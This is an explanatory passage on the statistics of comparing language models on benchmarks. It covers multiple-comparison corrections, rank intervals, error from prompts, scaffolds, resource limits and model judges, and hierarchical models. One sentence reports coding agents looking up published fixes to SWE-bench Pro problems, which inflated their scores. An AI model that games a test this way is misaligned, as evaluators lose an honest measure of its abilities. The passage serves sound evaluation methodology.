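The hierarchical model in *Time for a Change* is more suitable when the benchmarks differ greatly in size. It assumes that the true difference between the models varies across datasets around an overall average. It estimates that average by giving more weight to datasets that measure their own difference more precisely, so a benchmark with 30 problems influences the result less than one with 3,000.

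Bayesian methods also have no fixed minimum like 0.0625. If every win rate was equally plausible beforehand and A wins on all five benchmarks, the probability that A would win on most benchmarks of this kind is 98%. That figure still assumes the benchmarks are independent, so it is too high if they overlap.

### Correcting for 120 comparisons

Zhou and colleagues tested a leaderboard of 16 models, which contains 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. If all 16 models were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about six pairs would differ significantly by chance. By a formula that Arcuri and Briand give, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. The formula is for independent tests, but these pairs share models, so the actual risk is about 85%.

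The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Arcuri and Briand object that a practitioner has to choose a technique anyway, and that the correction encourages selective reporting. If two comparisons both have p-values of 0.04, neither is significant after correction, so a researcher may be tempted to publish only one of them and call it significant.

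As with a single test, the first objection is useful to a customer who has to pick a model, but it does not justify published claims about particular pairs of models. Without a correction, a leaderboard will produce more false claims as it includes more models.

The second objection describes a real temptation, but uncorrected tests create a similar one, because a researcher who tests 120 pairs of equal models at the 5% level can expect about six publishable false positives. Comparisons are also harder to hide on a public leaderboard, where readers can see which models are listed. Corrections cannot account for unreported comparisons, such as those among the variants a developer discarded before release. A more basic problem is that many researchers don't test at all. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 16% of which included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing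 models.

Corrections less severe than Bonferroni weaken Arcuri and Briand's example further. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. In an example from Demšar, three comparisons have p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0167, so only the first is significant. Holm's method compares the second with 0.025, so it is significant too. Holm's method needs no extra assumptions and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is no good reason to use Bonferroni for p-values.

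Hochberg's method starts by comparing the largest p-value with 0.05. In Arcuri and Briand's example the largest is 0.04, so both results are significant and a researcher has no reason to leave either one out. However, the method can exceed the intended error rate for some kinds of dependence between tests. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs and show how to calculate adjusted p-values. An evaluator can publish these next to the original p-values, which also satisfies Arcuri and Briand's request to report every p-value.

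Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The usual one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, where m is the number of tests, and counts the i smallest p-values as significant. If 60 of the 120 pairs have p-values below 0.025, all 60 are significant, and on average no more than about 5% of such findings should be false.

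Demšar considers this approach less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher has to choose an acceptable rate, but the 5% level in other tests is also a choice. A stronger objection is that many of the 120 pairs on a leaderboard are far apart, such as the first and last models, and these easy findings relax the threshold for close pairs. The false alarms are then likely to be in comparisons between neighbouring models, which readers care about most. The method is useful for deciding which pairs to investigate further, but not for announcing a new leader.

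The following table gives the gap that two models would need on 500 problems, for scores near 60% and a standard error of 2.2 points:

| Method | Standard errors | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 4.3 points |
| False discovery rate, if half the pairs are significant | 2.24 | 4.9 points |
| Bonferroni, one model chosen in advance against 15 others | 2.94 | 6.5 points |
| Tukey's method, all pairs | 3.43 | 7.5 points |
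| Bonferroni, all pairs | 3.53 | 7.8 points |

Holm's method first requires a difference of 7.8 points, then becomes less strict with each significant pair. Much of this strictness comes from testing all 120 pairs, so an evaluator who cares about only one model should compare only that model with the others. Corrections would also affect the few neighbouring pairs that Zhou and colleagues could separate. Gemini 3 Flash led QwQ-Plus by about 2.3 standard errors, less than the 2.94 needed for 15 comparisons.

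### Intervals for ranks

An evaluator can use corrected comparisons of all pairs of models to work out how certain a model's leaderboard rank is. The model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

In the example with five models, A and B were significantly better than E, and no other pair differed. The intervals are therefore:

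| Model | Rank by average | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 to 5 |

If the correction keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, all five intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time. Separate bootstrap intervals for each model's rank do not guarantee this. Intervals published beside the scores would also be easier to read than a list of 120 p-values.

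### Combining metrics and datasets

*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software from IBM that automates much of this work. The software chooses a test based on whether the results are paired and whether they are pass-or-fail or graded. For example, it uses McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results. It corrects the p-values with a variant of Holm's method, displays intervals for ranks, and draws a graph that links models whose scores do not differ significantly.

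When a benchmark has several metrics, the software rescales each one to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all models, reverses the metrics where lower is better, and averages them all for each problem. Results from different datasets cannot be paired by problem, so the software tests each pair of models separately on each dataset and combines the p-values using their harmonic mean.

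Ackerman and colleagues applied this to 15 models on CrossCodeEval, a code completion benchmark that has datasets in four programming languages and uses three metrics. All 105 pairs of models differed significantly. The top six models were the same as in a plain average, but their order changed slightly. Stable Code 3B, for example, rose from sixth to fourth.

This result supports the ranking less than it appears to. The models in second and third place had plain averages of 57.8% and 57.7%, so a significant difference between them may have no practical importance. The harmonic mean also depends mostly on the smallest p-value. If a pair of models has p-values of 0.001, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the four languages, the harmonic mean is 0.004. A small combined value is therefore evidence that the models differ on at least one language, but not that one is better overall. One model could be better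 at Python and the other at Java.

Many users will want to test only the leader against the runner-up. Ackerman and colleagues say that this needs no correction. That is reasonable for a two-sided test, because when many models are equally good, the top two tend to score close together. But their software sorts the models by score and applies one-sided tests in the direction of the observed order. This halves the p-values after the data have determined the direction, even though the paper warns users to fix the order before looking at the results.

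### What an average over benchmarks means

A plain average over benchmarks is a model's expected score on a problem drawn at random from a randomly chosen benchmark. It is the right summary for someone whose work resembles that mix of problems. Suppose model A scores 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, while model B scores 70% and 72%. B has the better plain average, 71% against 70%. But for a team that spends 90% of its time on coding and the rest on mathematics, A has the better weighted average, 78.0% against 70.2%.

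Demšar considers averages over unrelated datasets meaningless if the scores are not comparable, and notes that one very good or very bad result can outweigh all the others. Averages make more sense for related tasks, such as several sets of software repairs. Ranks limit the influence of extreme results, but with ranks a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of 20.

Benchmarks with large gaps between models also dominate an average. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, allows for this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. The model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the expected score an S-shaped function of

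slope × (the model's capability − the benchmark's difficulty)

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and a model one unit more capable scores 73%. On a benchmark three units easier, the same two models score 95% and 98%. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 23 points on one benchmark and 3 on the other. The index can also compare models that attempted different benchmarks, which a plain average cannot do fairly.

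The paper acknowledges that no single number fully describes a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second pattern in the scores, of borderline significance, that separates models good at agent tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. To test how much a single index loses, Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from scores on the other benchmarks. Three factors predicted them somewhat better than one with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, so the evidence for extra dimensions is mixed.

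A single index is enough for a broad question, such as how much models have improved over several years. Separate benchmark results are more useful when the reader has a particular task in mind, or when two models have similar averages but lead on different benchmarks. In those cases, the average depends mainly on the choice of benchmarks, and a small p-value does not make that choice less arbitrary.

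## Prompts, scaffolds and scorers as sources of error

Every benchmark score depends on choices that the evaluator keeps fixed, such as the prompt wording, the scaffold, the machine's memory limit and the scoring method. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when all of these stay the same, so their results don't show how a different prompt would change the scores.

Suppose a certain prompt lowers a model's score by 3 points compared with its average over all reasonable wordings. If an evaluator runs the model ten times with that prompt, all ten scores will be 3 points too low, apart from random variation between runs. Subtracting the same number from every score does not change their spread, so their standard deviation measures only the random variation.

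As with leaked problems, the error cancels in a comparison only if it affects both models equally. If the prompt lowers model A's score by 3 points and model B's by only 1, B has an undeserved 2-point advantage in every run. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and prompt.

### How much these choices change scores

Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing tried four prompts on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the incomplete answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%, even though the models' knowledge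 had not changed.

Scaffolds can have larger effects. The data company Snorkel AI lists scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Three of the models appear both with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, and with a scaffold from the model's developer:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% |
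| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 65.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 7.8 points with the Terminus 2 scaffold but trails by 3.1 points with the developers' own scaffolds. Each of the four scores has a published margin of ±2.5 to ±2.8 points, so chance could explain the 3.1-point deficit but not the 10.9-point swing.

Limits on computing resources can also change a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system killed any program that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, only 0.5% failed for that reason, and the score was 6 points higher.

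Extra resources raised the score, and fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, the score changed by no more than noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the extra resources also helped the model solve tasks. A memory limit can favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages, which uses up the memory when the limit is tight, while others write the calculations themselves.

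On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb, because the error in a comparison depends on how differently resource limits affect the two models, and Anthropic's post has no figures for that.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resources and gives every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. The benchmark now requires new runs after any change to prompts, tools or resources. If only the tests change, it requires only regrading the old attempts.

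Applying the same restrictions to two models can change the gap between their scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that agents often looked up the published fixes for problems in SWE-bench Pro. When it sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude's lead grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points.

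### An error that more problems cannot reduce

Call one combination of prompt, scaffold and scorer a configuration. If a model's expected score varies between configurations with variance c, and single results vary with variance v, then a score from one configuration and N problems has

variance = v/N + c

The ordinary standard error includes only v/N. Suppose the model scores about 50% and configurations differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. The last column gives the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contain the model's average over all configurations:

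| Problems | Ordinary margin | Correct margin | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±10.6 points | 93% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±5.9 points | 86% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±4.5 points | 66% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±4.0 points | 37% |

As more data are collected under one configuration, the ordinary confidence interval narrows around that configuration's average. This average usually differs from the average over all configurations, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the overall average.

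Messing found this pattern in 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Three language models judged each match with five different prompts, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value, which was 38.9%. Ordinary confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt contained that value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. If each result behaves like a coin toss, a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points between combinations is enough to explain the drop.

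Because of the constant term, developers can also gain by entering many variants of a model and publishing the best. For 27 variants at 3,464 votes per model, Messing projects an expected gain of 10 points on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale if people vote, 41 if one judge with one prompt replaces them, and 7 if the score is averaged over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models with six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Testing two models with one scaffold therefore leaves a standard error of at least 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, for a claim about the models in general, so the margin of error cannot fall below ±9.7 points, however many tasks the benchmark has. The leaderboard's intervals account only for reruns of the same tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs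 of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### When people or models do the scoring

Automatic grading, often by another language model, is increasingly central to evaluation, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement. Such a judge can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If it accepts a share h of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model whose true pass rate is p gets

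observed pass rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, true success rates of 70% and 60% are measured as 69% and 62%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the order is still right. The error is worse if the judge treats the models differently. The UK AI Security Institute notes that model judges tend to favour answers from their own family of models and can prefer longer ones. Suppose models A and B both have a true rate of 60%, and the judge still accepts 90% of each model's correct answers. If it accepts 30% of A's wrong answers but only 20% of B's, A appears to lead by 66% to 62%.

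Errors from prompts and scorers can be large. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that hints of prestige shifted language models' ratings by 12 to 13 points, and changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85 points. Automatic tests are also scorers, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

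Using several judges reduces the effect of errors they make independently. In Messing's data from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three prompts would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost.

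Adding judges cannot remove an error they all share. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately silly example about search engines, in which the evaluator defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword method, so BM25 gets a perfect score.

A sample of human judgements can correct for shared errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics on raw judge scores, and its software, evalstats, can correct them with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people score a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) to the judge's average over all the answers. Suppose the judge passes 66% of 1,000 answers, and people check 100 of them and find that it wrongly passed ten and wrongly failed four.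 The judge's pass rate on that sample was six points too high, so the corrected score is 60%, with a margin of about ±7.8 points. The judge's scores alone would have given a misleading 66% with a margin of ±2.9 points, and the 100 human scores alone would have given a margin of ±9.6 points.

This treats the human scores as correct. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy studied ratings of classroom teaching on which even experts agreed poorly. Standard measures made some models look better than people, but methods that accounted for the unreliable human ratings exposed important flaws.

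### How many ratings each item needs

When people disagree about an answer, a single rating depends on both the answer and the person who rated it. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how many responses per item a comparison of two models needs in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* Very few public datasets have many ratings per item, so they built a simulator and fitted it to real datasets, including tweets and online comments for which five people rated each item for offensiveness or toxicity. In the simulation, model A responds as the human raters do, and model B deviates by a chosen amount.

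For many common measures, five to ten responses per item from each model and from the raters were too few to reach statistical significance. With 1,000 items, the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's mean response and the raters' mean, required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

Homan and colleagues also found that for a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with up to 100 ratings each could work better. The measure used probably explains why this seems to contradict the rule that new problems are worth more than repeated attempts. Suppose single responses have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, and model B is 0.3 too high on every item. With five responses per item, a perfect model has a mean absolute error of 0.50 from noise alone, and B has 0.56. With 100 responses per item, the errors are 0.11 and 0.30, which are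 much easier to tell apart.

Adding items helped more than adding ratings per item when the measure only counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters. The same holds for an ordinary average of pass rates, so 25 ratings per item is not a general requirement. The simulation also treats responses to different items as independent, which they are not if one strict person rates many items.

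### A model with a term for each source

Averaging and resampling become awkward when problems, prompts and scorers all vary at once. A hierarchical model instead gives each source its own term:

log-odds of a pass = overall level + model + problem + prompt + scorer + (model × prompt) + (model × scorer)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures, so 0 means a 50% chance of a pass and 1 means 73%. Suppose the overall level is 0.4, model A adds 0.3, a hard problem subtracts 0.5, the prompt subtracts 0.1, a lenient scorer adds 0.1, and the two interactions are zero. The total is 0.2, or a 55% chance.

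A mixed-effects model is a statistical model that contains both fixed and random effects. The analyst estimates a separate value for each language model, called a fixed effect. The problems, prompts and scorers get random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from normal distributions, estimating the spread of each distribution from the data. In the gap between two language models, the prompt and scorer effects cancel, but their interactions with the language models remain. The data must include several prompts and scorers, preferably with every language model tested in every combination, because no statistical model can estimate the effect of a prompt that never changed.

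In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) applied this approach to a method of training models to summarise news. They fitted two statistical models, one in which the new method and the older baseline had the same average score and one in which their averages could differ, then tested how much better the second explained the data. The best model trained with the new method scored 44.72 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and the best baseline model scored 44.15.

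When all 30 combinations of three values of one training setting, two types of noise and five random seeds were included, the new method averaged 41.06 and the baseline 44.15, reversing the earlier result. The training setting accounted for 15.0% of the variance in the new method's scores and the random seed for only 0.7%. The method's inventors had set out to make training less sensitive to such settings, but the reversal counts against the claim that it works well without careful tuning. A developer who can find the right value may still prefer the new method.

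The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a related approach. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, this usually gave narrower intervals for performance on new problems than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It also revealed differences that can't be seen in the averages. The language models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their results varied more across the table questions.

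### How partial pooling works

A hierarchical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of their group, which is called partial pooling. In its simplest form,

estimate = weight × own score + (1 − weight) × group average

where the weight is s²/(s² + e²), s is the standard deviation of true scores within the group, and e is the standard error of this score. Suppose a language model averages 60% on coding benchmarks, with true scores that vary by 10 points, and gets 80% on a new one with 20 problems. The standard error is about 11 points, so the weight is 0.45 and the estimate is 69%. With 500 problems it would be 79%.

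Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, they fitted the results of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks, nested in the domains of coding and reasoning. The 95% intervals for two of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 34% to 40% |
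| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 3,270 | 80% to 83% | 75% to 78% |

Given the statistical model and its priors, each score has a 95% probability of lying in its interval. GPT-4o scores about 13 points higher on DS-1000 and 5 points higher on BoolQ. GPT-4o also did better in ordinary t-tests on the same two benchmarks. With thousands of questions, pooling changed the estimates only slightly. Pooling is more useful for expensive agent tasks, where an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results per benchmark.

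Luettgau and colleagues also call two models equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a wide interval can contain a narrow one even when the true scores differ. For example, a model tested on 20 problems might have an interval of 40% to 80%, which would contain another model's interval of 58% to 62%, but their true scores could be 15 points apart. The evaluator should instead use the fitted statistical model to get an interval for the difference in scores, and compare that interval with a margin chosen in advance.

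### What the fitted model assumes

Most evaluators who vary the prompt try only two or three wordings, which is too few to estimate a spread. Suppose the scores have an observed standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is:

| Prompts | True standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 to 64 points |
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points |
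| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |

The interval for the average score has to allow for this. With three prompts, and ignoring other errors, the standard error is 2/√3, or 1.15 points. The correct multiplier is 4.3, so the margin is ±5.0 points. Messing's formula uses the usual 1.96, which would give ±2.3. The Chatbot Arena test could not reveal this problem because it used the average over the 15 combinations as both the estimate and the true value. The test is good evidence for averaging over judges and prompts, but weak evidence that the interval would cover results with new judges and prompts.

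The statistical model also treats the prompts as interchangeable samples of one task, although evaluators write them deliberately. On MMLU, excluding one faulty prompt changed the result completely. Messing requires all prompts to keep the same task, content and answer format. This rule is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend on which prompts the analyst decides meet it.

A Bayesian prior can stabilise an estimate based on a few groups, but it then strongly influences that estimate. Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, which are 1.8 units apart in log-odds. Their prior put a 95% probability on the standard deviation between domains being below 0.2 units. With 8,025 questions, the prior hardly affects the two domain scores. But the spread between domains is estimated from only two domains, so the prior pulls that estimate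 down and probably makes the overall score look too certain. Analysts can check the prior's effect by refitting the statistical model with a wider prior and reporting both results.

Success rates may not follow the distribution that a statistical model assumes. On GAIA, a benchmark for agents, most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues therefore let each task have its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can peak near both 0% and 100%.

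### When to hold the prompt and scaffold fixed

An evaluator does not need a hierarchical model if the claim covers only the prompts and scorers in the test. For each problem, they can average each language model's results over those prompts and scorers, then resample the problems with a paired bootstrap. Messing recommends this kind of bootstrap for a fixed panel of prompts and judges. With two or three prompts, publishing the gap between models under each one is more informative than estimating a variance from them. Leads of 4, 5 and 3 points under three prompts are easy to interpret, as is a lead that changes sign between prompts.

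A scaffold should stay fixed when it is part of what the evaluator is comparing. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Gemini CLI will use each model inside its developer's scaffold, so results with other scaffolds are irrelevant. For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent. Likewise, a company that will always use one prompt should test with that prompt and with the memory limits of its own machines.

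To support a claim about the models themselves, an evaluator needs to test both models in each of several scaffolds. Using the same prompt for both can be unfair if a developer has spent weeks adjusting it to one of them. The evaluator can either use prompts that nobody tuned for either model, or give both the same tuning budget on problems outside the test set. Unlike a scaffold, the judge is never part of the product users receive, so its mistakes add error to the comparison even if the evaluator has good reasons to use only one judge.
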